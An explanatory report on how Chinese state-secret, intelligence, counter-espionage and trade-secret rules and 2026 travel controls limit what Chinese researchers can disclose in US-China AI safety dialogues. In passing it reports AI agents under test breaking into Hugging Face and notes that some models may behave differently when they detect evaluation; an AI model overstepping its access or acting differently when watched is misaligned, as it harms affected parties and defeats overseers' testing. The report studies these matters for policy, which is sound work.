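# Chinese secrecy laws and international dialogue on AI safety

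## What AI safety dialogues with China ask participants to disclose

China's secrecy laws limit what people in the country may tell foreigners about matters that touch national security, which can include much of the work on advanced artificial intelligence. This matters for AI safety because Chinese and foreign experts now meet regularly to discuss how frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, could do serious harm. A model might help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, or it might escape human control. These meetings work best when participants can say what their own side has built, tested and seen go wrong, but some cannot share this and others prefer not to.

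Many of the meetings are between China and the United States, which are strategic rivals. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) points out that the two countries account for most of the world's progress in AI.

### Official talks, private talks and shared research

Diplomats classify dialogues by who takes part. Xu and Sun (2024), in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, give the usual definitions: Track I talks are between governments, Track 1.5 talks include both officials and private experts, and Track II talks include only private experts.

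On Track I, the US and Chinese governments held a single meeting about AI, in Geneva in May 2024, and agreed in 2026 to resume talks. A Track 1.5 dialogue met in Beijing in August 2026. According to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026), it brought Chinese government agencies, local authorities and think tanks together with the Asia Society and other American participants to discuss AI and trade. The longest-running Track II dialogue on AI may be the one that the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have convened since October 2019 (Brookings, 2025).

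R. David Edelman, an American participant in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that private talks let people explore ideas while governments keep "total deniability" about the results. Participants speak for themselves, and organisers often promise that nobody outside will learn who said what. But in *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for organisers, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) expect participants from Chinese institutions to have closer government connections on average than their American counterparts, and warn that this may limit what they can say.

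Scientific assessments, in which a large group of experts reviews the evidence on a problem, also raise the question of disclosure. The main example is the *International AI Safety Report*, which the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. More than 100 experts contributed to its second edition, nominated or supported by over 30 countries and international organisations, including China (Xu, 2026, *Seminar discusses global challenges and the need for shared governance*). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, as a contributor.

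Joint research probably requires participants to disclose the most detail, since co-authors need each other's data, code and test results. US and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other pair of countries, and according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), China has been the Americans' largest foreign collaborator since 2017. However, most American papers on AI safety have no foreign co-author.

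### Who comes from China

Concordia AI counts 12 Track II dialogues on AI between China and the West, according to Kimmel, a former US diplomat who now works on AI safety. Kimmel was writing shortly before the September 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. Concordia AI's earlier report, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), counted eight dialogues focused on AI since 2022, only two of them mainly about frontier AI safety. That count included Track 1.5 talks, so the two numbers may not be directly comparable, but the number of dialogues has probably grown.

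The same 2024 survey found that the participants were mainly foreign-policy and military experts, with fewer academic scientists, company representatives or specialists in fields such as biosecurity. Xu and Sun complained of the same imbalance three weeks later. Sun is a fellow at Tsinghua CISS, so the criticism comes partly from inside the system. However, they list Concordia AI's work among their resources, so they may be repeating the survey's observation rather than making their own. Because serving officers are officials, the military experts in a Track II dialogue are usually retired officers or defence scholars.

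The mix of participants may have changed a little since then. The Chinese delegation to a Track II dialogue on the digital economy in October 2025 included the dean of Peking University's School of Integrated Circuits, the executive secretary of the national semiconductor industry association and an executive from a chip-materials company, alongside professors of law and trade. But the agreed text in the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025) still called for AI companies to join the talks and for more technical experts on government delegations.

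The clearest exception is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series convened by leading computer scientists, including Bengio, Stuart Russell and, from China, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. Several Chinese company representatives attended its March 2024 meeting. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* reports that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is also closely involved. The academy is a good example of a state-linked institute. Guest and colleagues describe it as a quasi-government organisation that is funded by the central and municipal governments and also develops frontier models. Leading Chinese institutions launched a newer body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* groups it with the government-backed AI safety institutes of other countries.

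Some of what looks like reticence at these meetings must be ignorance. A foreign-policy scholar, for example, has probably never seen the results of a company's internal tests and so can't reveal them. Officials may be no better informed. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that no single American institution is clearly responsible for evaluating models, and that China has a parallel problem with a different structure.

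### Five kinds of information

The questions that foreign participants put to Chinese ones, and Chinese participants to foreign ones, fall mostly under five heads.

Compute means the chips and data centres that train and run AI models, and the amount of calculation they deliver. A government that knows its rival's compute can estimate how large a model the rival could train next, and any agreement to limit training would have to start from such figures. Kimmel mentions one proposal, Plan A, that envisages declarations of compute and a pause in training by 2029. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, doubts that arms control is the right framework yet, partly because the data for it do not exist. Without the data, each side has to plan from guesses about the other. Disclosing compute is awkward for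 Chinese participants, however, because the United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China and honest figures would also show how well the restrictions work.

A model's capabilities are what it can do. Anyone can measure them for an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are free to download, so disclosure matters mainly for unreleased models. In *Topics for track IIs*, a brief on what such dialogues can cover without leaking sensitive information, Guest and Williams (2024) note that experts could discuss "red lines", the things AI developers should never do, more productively if they could cite experiments on unreleased models. Without that evidence, they may prepare for outdated dangers. A country that lacks information about its rival's models may also overestimate them and cut corners on safety to keep up. But more disclosure may not always make a race safer. Guest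 and Williams cite one formal model in which it makes a race more dangerous, and a later one in which it does so only when a small lead in performance greatly raises the chance of getting to the new technology first. Both rest on strong assumptions, such as that each developer behaves as a single, perfectly rational actor.

Disclosures about military applications cover which weapons, command systems and intelligence tools use AI, and which decisions are left to humans. The concern is accidental war. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of Tsinghua CISS, warns in Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* that one side could misread a malfunctioning AI system as a deliberate attack. An adversary that knows how the system works and which people are responsible for it is more likely to recognise a fault. Guest and colleagues nevertheless advise organisers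 of safety dialogues to avoid focusing on military uses, because national security encourages zero-sum thinking. A commentary in China-US Focus, by contrast, expects the most productive talks on military AI to happen in Track II, through work on terminology, case studies and simulations, which requires much less disclosure than discussing real deployments would.

Evaluation results are the outcomes of tests on a model. The most sensitive come from dangerous-capability evaluations, which check whether a model could help with serious harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon, or could escape human control. Foreign governments want these results because models cross borders easily. If a model passes in one country and fails in another, the testers have to share details to find out whether the model or the test is at fault. At the Brookings discussion that China Daily covered, Matt Sheehan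 of the Carnegie Endowment raised the further problem that some systems may behave differently once they detect that they are being evaluated. If a laboratory has seen this and doesn't disclose it, others will rely on invalid scores.

Chinese scholars have readily offered to exchange methods. Xiao proposes technical exchanges on safety evaluation, and Cai Cuihong of Fudan University lists evaluation methods and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) among the things the two countries could share. Neither proposal includes sharing the results of particular tests on particular Chinese models.

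Incidents are events in which an AI system causes serious harm, or nearly does, during testing or use. The other side wants to hear about them quickly, before the harm spreads or someone mistakes it for a hostile act, and later wants enough detail to avoid the same failure. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS cites reports that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI helped contain the episode, which it treats as a case for cooperation on unexpected failures. If the agents had reached a Chinese government network instead, and nobody in Washington had called, Beijing might well have first suspected an American attack. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) describes the incident channel meant to address this risk, a warning line between the two governments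 that US officials announced just before the September summit.

The five overlap, so it is hard to keep one secret while discussing another. Guest and Williams give the example of a participant who mentions that a developer has begun red-teaming for a particular danger. Listeners may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that the developer's models are close to posing that danger. A participant who talks mainly about cyberattacks may seem to have seen new cyber capabilities at home. A careful participant therefore has to consider which subjects to raise as well as which facts to disclose.

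### Four reasons to say nothing

A Chinese scientist at one of these meetings may change the subject when an American asks whether a Chinese laboratory has seen a model try to evade its monitors. This has at least four possible explanations, and they call for different responses.

Chinese law may forbid a scientist to answer, because the information is a state secret or is covered by another rule on what people in China can pass abroad. In that case, neither the scientist's goodwill nor the organisers' promises of confidentiality make a difference. Only the state can release the information, which is one reason that Kyle Chan of Brookings, in China Daily's report, stresses the importance of an official dialogue with a "green light from the top in China".

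*The law is unclear.* A scientist may be allowed to answer a question but have no safe way to find out. Disclosing something restricted could lead to an investigation, whereas staying silent unnecessarily only makes the meeting a little less useful, so scientists avoid many topics that the rules don't cover. A clear written list of permitted topics would reduce this problem, but it wouldn't help with information that really is secret.

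Guest and Williams observe that AI developers may be wary of letting employees attend Track II events at all, for fear that employees will reveal what the company has achieved internally. This applies to American companies as much as to Chinese ones, and unlike a national law, it probably varies from firm to firm.

Silence helps in bargaining, because a negotiator who gives information away has less to trade. Kimmel thinks that China is reluctant to offer the transparency on which arms control depends and may prefer to catch up before it negotiates. He also reports the view of American hawks that drawn-out talks suit Beijing because they delay any change, though he adds that both governments may have reasons to talk and do nothing. Cai, who is more sympathetic to China, wants exchanges to be mutual and says that China would not accept a passive place in assessment frameworks that the United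 States alone defines. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former US officials openly recommend the talks as a source of insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, which a Chinese official could fairly read as a reason to say less. A government that withholds information to bargain with it should disclose more when the other side offers something comparable.

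The four reasons for withholding information are hard to tell apart from across the table, and a participant can always cite the law when the real motive is commercial or tactical. Experienced people also differ on which topics are promising. Kimmel asked seven former US officials and six people involved in Track II or AI safety work to rate twelve topics for government talks. The former officials gave only two a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and the use of new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The other group was more hopeful on nearly every topic. The sample is tiny and came from Kimmel's professional contacts and referrals, but it suggests that people who have attended different kinds of meetings form different views of how much their counterparts could be persuaded to say.

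## How Chinese law decides what an AI researcher may say abroad

Several sets of Chinese rules apply at once to what an AI researcher may tell a foreigner, and a disclosure that is lawful under one may break another. China has no official list of what is allowed. Who can release a piece of information depends on what kind it is. A company can publish its own trade secrets, but only the state can release state secrets. Some information is neither but still bears on national security, and it is hard to find anyone who can say reliably in advance whether it may be shared.

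The rules cover contact with foreigners inside China as well as abroad, so moving a meeting from Geneva to Beijing doesn't help.

### What the state can classify

Article 2 of the State Secrets Law (*中华人民共和国保守国家秘密法*, 2024) defines a state secret as a matter that concerns national security and interests, that an authorised body has designated through a legal procedure, and that only a limited group may know for a set time. China's legislature last revised the law in February 2024, and the Japanese trade agency JETRO still listed that revision as the latest when it updated its translation, *中華人民共和国国家秘密保護法（仮訳）* (2026), in March 2026.

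Science has its own, more detailed secrecy rules. In 2015, the science ministry and the national secrecy administration, which oversees classification, issued the Provisions on Secrecy in Science and Technology (*科学技术保密规定*) to replace a 1995 version. The 2015 provisions appear to be still in force, because the secrecy administration's 2025 rules on classification (*国家秘密定密管理规定*) do not list them among the instruments they repeal.

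Under Article 9 of the provisions, officials should classify a scientific matter if its disclosure could do any of the following:

- weaken national defence or public security
- lower China's international competitiveness in science and technology
- hold back the country's long-term economic and social development
- harm its reputation, rights or foreign relations.

The second of these is the most troublesome for AI. It would easily cover a training method that puts a Chinese laboratory ahead of its American rivals, even if the method had no military use. The last could in principle cover an embarrassing safety failure, although treating one company's faulty chatbot as a matter of national reputation would require a broad reading.

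Article 11 bars officials from classifying a matter that is already public in China or abroad, or one whose spread they can't effectively control. They also may not classify technology that has no international competitiveness and no bearing on defence or public security. A published paper or an open-weight model should therefore be safe to discuss. Unfortunately for safety dialogues, the article also makes outdated systems the easiest to talk about, while the strongest unreleased models are the most likely to qualify as secrets.

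Once a matter is a state science and technology secret, Article 19 identifies the core information within it that needs protection. This includes the goals and technical route of a classified project, data in sensitive fields, and key know-how, parameters and processes. The article applies only to matters that already meet the definition of such a secret, so the word "parameters" doesn't make every AI model's trained weights secret.

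An ordinary company can't classify information without authorisation. Central and provincial bodies can use all three grades (top secret, secret and confidential), city-level bodies can use the lower two, and each can authorise other organisations to do the same. The provisions tie these decisions to official stages of a research project, such as approval, evaluation of results and final acceptance. A private company that trains a model with its own money may not go through any of these stages, so much of what such companies know has probably never been formally reviewed for classification. This favours openness only if the absence of a review counts as permission.

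Officials are supposed to classify information using a list for each field, which gives the grade, duration and permitted audience of each secret matter. Under the 2025 rules, they may not depart from the listed grade. But the State Secrets Law requires publication of these lists only "within a relevant range", and a list may itself be secret. In mapping, for example, the public version of the catalogue of state secrets (*测绘地理信息管理工作国家秘密目录*, 2020) puts the parameters for converting between China's national coordinate systems at the secret grade, but some other rows contain only the word "omitted". The accompanying rules on the scope of mapping secrets (*测绘地理信息管理工作国家秘密范围的规定*, 2020) allow the confidential grade for matters whose disclosure would harm the country's core technical level in mapping. A similar test for AI would cover a great deal, and a researcher outside the permitted audience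 might never learn that the test existed.

### Protect first, then ask

Under Article 15 of the provisions, anyone who produces a matter that needs classification must protect it first and then apply to have it classified. A laboratory therefore cannot treat new results as open just because nobody has classified them yet. An organisation without classification powers applies to the body above it. If there is no such body, it applies to the ministry or department that oversees its field, and failing that to the provincial science department. An individual who has completed a result alone applies to the provincial department once tests have shown the result to be mature and reliable.

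Article 17 of the State Secrets Law sets out a similar order for state bodies and other organisations that handle secrets. The State Council's implementing regulations (*中华人民共和国保守国家秘密法实施条例*, 2024) add deadlines for matters that seem to meet the legal definition but appear on no list. The organisation proposes a grade, protects the information and reports within ten working days. The secrecy administration then has ten working days to decide. If two organisations disagree about the grade of an existing secret, the higher proposed grade applies until the dispute is settled.

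This is a sensible way to protect secrets, but it makes conversation difficult. Suppose a Chinese laboratory finds that its new model is unusually good at planning cyberattacks, and one of its scientists is due at a safety meeting the following week. If the laboratory thinks the result might qualify as secret, it has to treat it as secret while it waits for a ruling, which can easily come after the meeting. Asking for a ruling may also lead to a classification that nobody would otherwise have made, so a scientist who wants to speak freely may prefer not to ask.

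The 2025 rules also limit what officials can classify. Article 4 requires classification to be minimal and precise. Article 29 forbids officials to classify trade secrets, work secrets, personal privacy, matters that are already lawfully public and matters that the public needs to know widely. Where possible, officials should mark the specific points in a document that are secret, so that one sensitive sentence doesn't make the whole document classified. Officials can be disciplined for classifying too much or too little if the consequences are serious.

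It is doubtful that this changes much. The secrecy administration's provisional classification rules (*国家秘密定密管理暂行规定*, 2014) contained the same requirement of minimal and precise classification, in the same words, eleven years earlier. The incentives also still favour classifying too much, because the harm from a leak is visible and has an obvious culprit, while the harm from an unnecessary secret, such as a warning that never reached a foreign laboratory, is hard to trace to anybody.

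### Before a trip, a talk or a paper

Article 29 of the 2015 provisions places some duties only on classified personnel, the people whose posts involve state secrets. They must report to their employer's secrecy office before they take part in scientific exchanges with foreigners. They also need a secrecy review before they publish a paper, apply for a patent or join an academic exchange, and they need approval to leave China. Employers may impose similar duties on other scientists by contract or internal policy.

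Article 30 bars everyone from disclosing state science and technology secrets in public lectures, study visits, joint research, papers, exhibitions or anything posted online. Article 29 of the State Secrets Law also bans state secrets from private contacts and correspondence. An organiser's promise of confidentiality doesn't protect the researcher, because telling the foreigner is itself the offence.

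There is a lawful way to share secrets with foreigners. Under Article 32 of the provisions, the approval depends on the grade:

| Grade of the secret | Who can approve its release to a foreign party |
|---|---|
| Confidential | The responsible central or provincial department |
| Secret | The responsible central department |
| Top secret | In principle nobody; if it is truly necessary, the national science administration, after the responsible central department consents |

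The foreign recipient must also sign a confidentiality agreement. Article 37 of the State Secrets Law leaves the details to other state rules, and the implementing regulations require a review and an assessment before the handover. This could work for a small joint project with named partners, but it is hard to imagine it working for a roundtable with thirty foreign experts, where nobody knows beforehand which questions will come up.

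The science ministry and the secrecy administration run a reminder system for foreign scientific exchange (*对外科技交流保密提醒制度*), which applies to organisations whose exchanges touch on state secrets. Before classified personnel travel to such an exchange, their employer, such as a university or institute, gives them a code of conduct, has them sign a promise to keep secrets and enters them in a register. Frequent travellers can complete these steps once a year. For an exchange inside China, classified personnel report to their employer beforehand, and the employer records that it has reminded them of their secrecy duties. The published text is undated, so the forms in use today may differ.

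Under the code of conduct, classified personnel should not discuss secrets in venues provided by the foreign side or in public places that foreigners use. They may not take a laptop containing secrets abroad without approval, and they may never take top-secret material abroad. If an emergency abroad threatens secret material they are carrying, they should destroy it at once and report to their employer. These rules do not forbid discussing, for example, how to design a safety test. But a scientist who has just signed a promise to follow them is probably thinking more about what could go wrong at the meeting than about what the other side might learn from a frank answer.

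### Deciding after the fact

Article 2 of the State Secrets Law suggests that people can know what is secret, because information becomes a state secret only after it is designated as one. The 2025 rules also suggest this, since they require officials to record who made each decision and on what basis, and to mark the document with its secrecy grade and duration. If so, a researcher could check a document's label to decide what to say.

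Under Article 53, investigators of a suspected leak who need to know whether the information was a state secret, and of what grade, ask the national secrecy administration or a provincial one for an appraisal. This appraisal comes after the researcher has already spoken. The implementing regulations allow 30 days for it, with a possible extension of another 30, not counting time spent consulting experts.

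Chinese courts can convict a person of supplying state secrets to foreigners even if the item had no secrecy mark. Under Article 5 of the Supreme People's Court's *Interpretations of Certain Issues Regarding the Specific Laws to be Used* (2000), in force since January 2001, courts should convict in such cases if the person knew or should have known that the item bore on national security and interests.

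Whether these rules contradict Article 2 depends on what the appraisers do. They may check only whether an authorised body had designated the matter, or whether it matches an entry on an official list. The implementing regulations give this reading some support, since they base appraisal on secrecy law and the lists. The court's rule on unmarked items would then apply to people who pass on a properly designated secret that someone forgot to stamp. But appraisers may also look at information that nobody had considered before, conclude that it meets the legal test and treat it as having been secret all along. The texts don't clearly rule this out, and the phrase "should have known" makes it easy for a judge to infer from the harm that the person should have known the information was secret.

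Article 25 lets state bodies and organisations that handle secrets ask the secrecy administrations to decide whether information is secret. The same administrations would carry out any later appraisal. A researcher who wants a decision before travelling cannot apply individually and has to persuade an employer to ask.

Under the measures for investigating leaks (*泄密案件查处办法*) that took effect in 2018, a person leaks a state secret by letting someone unauthorised learn it. A person also counts as having leaked a secret if it has gone beyond the permitted circle and they cannot prove that nobody unauthorised learned it. For example, someone who left a secret file with an unauthorised interpreter would have to show that the interpreter never opened it.

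### Sensitive information that nobody has classified

Even a researcher who could be certain that a fact was not a state secret would have other rules to consider, the broadest being the criminal law on "intelligence". Article 111 of the *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020), in China Daily's English edition, punishes anyone who illegally provides "state secrets or intelligence" to an overseas organisation or individual. The Supreme People's Court defines intelligence as matters that bear on national security and interests and are either not yet public or should not be public under the relevant rules. Information can meet this definition without an official having designated it as intelligence.

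The definition normally excludes public information and private information with no connection to national security. But "national security" can be read broadly, and official writing encourages people to read it that way. In *保守国家秘密,没有“局外人”*, an article for National Security Education Day, Ren (2026) argued that no one is an "outsider" to secrecy and that secrecy work should follow national security into every field it enters. No court is bound to follow this educational slogan, but Chinese engineers hear the message every April and are more likely to remember it than the exact wording of Article 11.

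The court's 2001 interpretation provided for appraising state secrets but did not mention appraising intelligence. Under both the 2024 implementing regulations and the Counter-Espionage Law, the secrecy administrations now appraise intelligence too. This might make prosecutions more consistent, but it does little to help a researcher decide what to say, because an appraisal takes place only once there is a case.

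Since its revision in 2023, the Counter-Espionage Law (*中华人民共和国反间谍法*) has gone further still, with a definition of espionage that covers state secrets, intelligence and "any other document, data, material or article" related to national security (China Daily, *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2023). A table of benchmark results or a log of a model's behaviour during a test could be such a document.

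The clause applies only when a foreign body or person carries out, directs or funds the activity, or when someone in China colludes with them. A researcher who answers an unexpected question over coffee has not obviously colluded with anyone, though regular contact or a foreign grant might look worse. Article 111 of the Criminal Law also still covers only state secrets and intelligence, so a researcher who shares other information should face administrative penalties rather than years in prison. But "intelligence" is broad enough to cover most non-public documents about national security, so the distinction may not protect many people.

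The same clause affects foreigners who ask questions. Espionage includes "spying out" protected information as well as handing it over, and the state can expel a foreign offender and bar their return for ten years. Chinese citizens must report espionage when they discover it, so members of a Chinese delegation may be careful around each other as well as around their hosts.

Harmless facts can become sensitive when combined. Article 36 of the State Secrets Law requires organisations to protect data that become a state secret through aggregation or linkage. Under Article 35 of the 2025 rules, if combined data reach a certain precision or scale and meet the legal test for a secret, but are not on any list, the organisation must first protect them and then ask the relevant central body. For example, a table of chip purchases by every large Chinese developer could show how much computing power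 the country has, even though one company's purchases may mean little. Scientific assessments could run into the same problem because they gather scattered results.

Chinese law also restricts "important data", which the Data Security Law treats separately from state secrets. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect*, warns that the risk of holding such data is higher when they concern government agencies, state-owned enterprises or sensitive sectors, and advises clients to store and process data inside China where possible. Regulators manage data security sector by sector. The transport ministry, for instance, issued its own measures (*交通运输数据安全管理办法*, 2026) in June 2026, which make whoever manages a line of business responsible for its data too. An AI company that tests a model on hospital records or power-grid data may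 therefore have to follow the rules of the data's sector as well as its own. Separate rules cover software flaws.

Officials and state institutes must also protect "work secrets", which is information that is not a state secret but would have some adverse effect if it leaked. Article 64 of the State Secrets Law requires this protection, and the implementing regulations have each central body define work secrets for its own field. A regulator's draft safety standard could well be one, as could a summary of incidents that companies have reported to it. The duty falls on state bodies and organisations that handle state secrets, so an ordinary company isn't covered merely because it holds information that might embarrass a ministry. As a result, a dialogue participant from a government-run testing centre may be unable to share results that a private company could release freely.

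### What belongs to the company

Most employees of Chinese AI companies are probably more likely to break the ordinary rule against revealing their employer's secrets than any other rule. The market regulator's Regulations on the Protection of Trade Secrets (*商业秘密保护规定*, 2026) took effect on 1 June 2026. A trade secret is commercial information that is not publicly known, that has commercial value and that its owner takes reasonable measures to protect. The regulations list data, algorithms, code and customers' names as examples. Failed experiments also count if they have commercial value. This is an obstacle for AI safety, because other laboratories often need to know which safety measures didn't work.

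Cheng (2026), in *New Chinese trade secret regulations take effect*, reported that the regulations were the first in China to explicitly protect data and algorithms. But *New Trade Secret Protection Rules in China*, on the blog China IPR, stresses that they are only a departmental rule, which ranks below a statute and can't widen the law on which it is based. It adds that owners of trade secrets have rarely used this kind of administrative enforcement. On that view, the new wording makes it easier to argue that an algorithm is a trade secret, but it doesn't immediately protect information that was previously unprotected.

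An English translation in China IP Law Update's *China's State Administration for Market Regulation Releases Regulations* (2026) also shows how much the rules leave to a trade secret's owner. The suggested protective measures include graded access, anonymised data and activity logs for cross-border collaboration, so the regulator expects companies to work with foreigners. A company can let its researchers discuss a failed experiment if it sees some benefit in doing so. The rules also allow people to disclose trade secrets to Chinese authorities to expose crime or protect the public, but this exception doesn't cover disclosure to foreign scientists, even when the discovery is worrying.

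### The penalties

The consequences range from a reprimand at work to execution. For people who supply information to foreigners, the Supreme People's Court tied the sentences in Article 111 to the classification level and number of the secrets.

| Conduct | Usual penalty |
|---|---|
| Supplying one top-secret matter, or three or more at the secret grade | Ten years to life in prison |
| Supplying one matter at the secret grade, or three or more at the confidential grade | Five to ten years in prison |
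| Supplying a confidential matter, or intelligence | Up to five years in prison, or a lighter penalty such as short-term custody |
| Espionage that falls short of a crime | A warning or up to 15 days' detention, and a fine normally of up to 50,000 yuan for an individual |
| Breaking the State Secrets Law without committing a crime | Discipline at work and loss of any illegal gains |
| Infringing a trade secret | A fine of 100,000 to 1 million yuan, or up to 5 million in serious cases |

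Courts can impose heavier sentences if the disclosure of state secrets or intelligence did serious damage, and Article 113 of the Criminal Law allows the death penalty in the gravest cases under Article 111. A scientist who reveals a test score at a safety workshop is very unlikely to face such penalties. But the state also has milder measures that are easier to use. For example, the security authorities can stop a Chinese citizen from leaving the country if they think the trip could endanger national security. Even a short ban would be a serious setback for an academic whose career depends on international work.

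### Four questions for one researcher

A hypothetical researcher works in an unclassified post at a private Chinese company that develops large AI models and has sold a system to the military. At a Track II meeting abroad, where the organisers have promised confidentiality, a foreign participant asks the researcher four questions.

*How well did your released model score on this test?* If the company has published the score, the answer is safe. Article 11 of the 2015 provisions prevents officials from classifying what is already public, published results can't be a trade secret, and public information is normally not intelligence. If the score is unpublished but the model's weights are open, the risk is still low, since any listener could run the test. The risk rises if the model is available only through the company's own service and the company keeps its internal results confidential. The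 researcher would then need the employer's permission.

A Chinese researcher who is asked abroad how their company's unreleased model scored on a test may not answer without the company's consent, because an unpublished result with commercial value is a typical trade secret. Even with consent, answering may be illegal. If the model belongs to a classified project, the researcher also needs state approval. If it is an ordinary commercial product, the legal risk depends largely on what the test measures. A score in school mathematics has little to do with national security, but a score for finding weaknesses in power-grid software is plainly relevant to it. Because that score is also non-public, a prosecutor could call it intelligence even if no official had ever looked at it.

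*How many chips does your company have?* Whether a researcher may answer this is also uncertain. The company may treat the figure as a trade secret, in which case the researcher needs permission. A single company's total doesn't look like a scientific secret under Article 19, and it may already be in a financial report. But the figure could also show how well American export controls work, which gives it some connection to national interests. A researcher can safely give a rounded figure from a published report, but a sensible one would not disclose an exact count by chip type.

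*Which military organisation is your customer?* The researcher should refuse to answer. The trade secret rules cover customers' names, and the contract very likely contains a confidentiality clause. More importantly, secrets about the armed forces fall under the State Secrets Law, and the Central Military Commission sets the list of military secrets. The exclusions in the 2015 provisions don't help here, because those provisions leave defence technology to separate rules. If the buyer's name had appeared in a public tender, the researcher would have a reasonable defence for disclosing it, but would gain nothing by doing so in front of foreigners.

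The company could solve much of this by giving the researcher a short list of approved answers. But it would have to ask the authorities about the more sensitive ones, and a company's written approval doesn't bind the secrecy administration if a case arises later.

### Has the law become stricter?

The law firm Morrison Foerster says the 2024 revision of the State Secrets Law expands the range of protected information, mainly because the law now mentions work secrets. The firm also points to the new provision on aggregated data. It therefore advises multinational companies to classify information they receive from government bodies, train staff and limit access during internal investigations.

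A commentator writing as Geotechnopolit argues in *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* that foreigners have overreacted. A 2005 law already required civil servants to protect work secrets, and the United States has a comparable category, controlled unclassified information. Regulations from 2014 already allowed officials to question people and examine documents during secrecy inspections. Lawmakers also added a requirement that lists of secret matters be necessary and reasonable, after some members worried about excessive classification. The commentator concedes that the new wording on work secrets creates a more ambiguous area, and that businesses have a legitimate interest in knowing its limits.

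The disagreement is smaller than it looks, since Morrison Foerster also points out that other rules already protected work secrets. For the State Secrets Law, the view that it tidied up existing rules seems more convincing to me.

Most of its new text restates older rules or calls for officials to classify information more carefully. A few additions impose new constraints, such as a duty to protect combined data and a limit on foreign travel for people who have recently left classified posts.

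In *关于《中华人民共和国反间谍法（修订草案）》的说明*, the official explanation of the draft revision to the Counter-Espionage Law, Wu (2023) gave an unclear concept of espionage as one reason for the revision. Wu also argued that spies had moved into more fields and were pursuing more varied targets, and the revision extended the definition to documents and data that are neither state secrets nor intelligence. Because the longer definition ends with an open-ended category, it does not give researchers a clearer idea of what is safe to say.

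The rule of minimal and precise classification binds only the officials who designate state secrets, so a court could still treat an unlabelled result as intelligence. If officials followed the rule perfectly, fewer AI results would be labelled secret. The maximum sentence for disclosing the unlabelled results would usually be lower, but researchers would no longer have the label, which is the only clear warning the system provides.

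## The 2026 travel controls on Chinese AI specialists

Chinese researchers can speak at meetings abroad only if the state lets them leave the country. People in classified posts have long needed permission to do so. In 2026 the government reportedly began requiring leading AI specialists at private companies to get permission too. A new regulation that year gave officials another ground for stopping people at the border. The regulation is public, but the evidence for the approval requirement comes from anonymous sources, nearly all of whom spoke to Bloomberg.

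### From advice to approval

In May 2026, Bloomberg reported that Chinese government agencies had begun telling founders, researchers and executives at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, that they needed approval before any trip abroad. Officials chose people by how important they judged each one to be to the country, rather than by rank or employer alone. It is unclear how many people this covers. ThePrint's reprint of the 26 May report, *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba* (2026), also describes earlier, looser controls. In 2025, according to the Wall Street Journal, Chinese authorities told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States but did not ban them from going. Some engineers at private firms also had to report foreign trips, though not necessarily to wait for permission.

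Noqta's *China Limits Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at DeepSeek, Alibaba* (2026) adds that some staff have reportedly handed in their passports. This report is weak evidence, because the Bloomberg text mentions held passports only for Communist Party officials and senior executives of state-owned enterprises.

New rules on outbound investment took effect on 1 July. Article 13, translated in Tracking People's Daily's *Breakdown & Analysis of China's New Outbound Investment Regulations*, bars investors from using staff postings, technical guidance or training to transfer technology that China does not allow them to export. They need permission to transfer export-restricted technology in these ways. The article covers people and companies investing abroad, so it shouldn't affect a scientist who flies to Geneva for a two-day workshop. It could affect a Chinese AI company whose safety team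 trains engineers at a foreign subsidiary. Article 22 could also slow the investigation of an AI incident abroad. Before a company in China gives evidence to foreign law enforcement, it must comply with Chinese rules on state secrets, data and technology exports, and get official permission where the law requires it.

On 31 July, the State Council, China's cabinet, published its regulation on leaving and entering the country, which came into force on 15 September. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now also needed approval to travel, even for short trips. According to the summary in Newtalk's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026), the requirement was not a blanket ban, and it was unclear whether it covered the families of all restricted specialists.

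Outlets in several languages repeated the two Bloomberg stories, which makes the evidence look broader than it is. Reuters said in *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (2026) that it could not immediately verify the May report. The industry ministry, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond to Bloomberg's requests for comment.

In Sing Tao Daily's *中國收緊AI人才出境管控 涉密人員家屬出境須審批* (2026), an executive at a well-known Chinese AI chip company told the newspaper that the firm's staff who handle classified information, the executive included, had faced exit restrictions for several years and needed strict approval even to visit Hong Kong. This suggests that parts of the industry faced travel controls well before 2026. The executive's spouse and children could travel freely, which is consistent with Bloomberg's account that only some families are affected.

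Officials had already tried similar measures in another strategic industry, rare earths, which are metals used in magnets and electronics. According to Asia Times (2026), the pilot schemes began after state media reported in June 2025 that senior executives were resigning. Relatives of core staff had to apply well before travelling abroad, and employees in key posts had to tell the Party organisation if their children planned to study overseas.

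### The Manus affair

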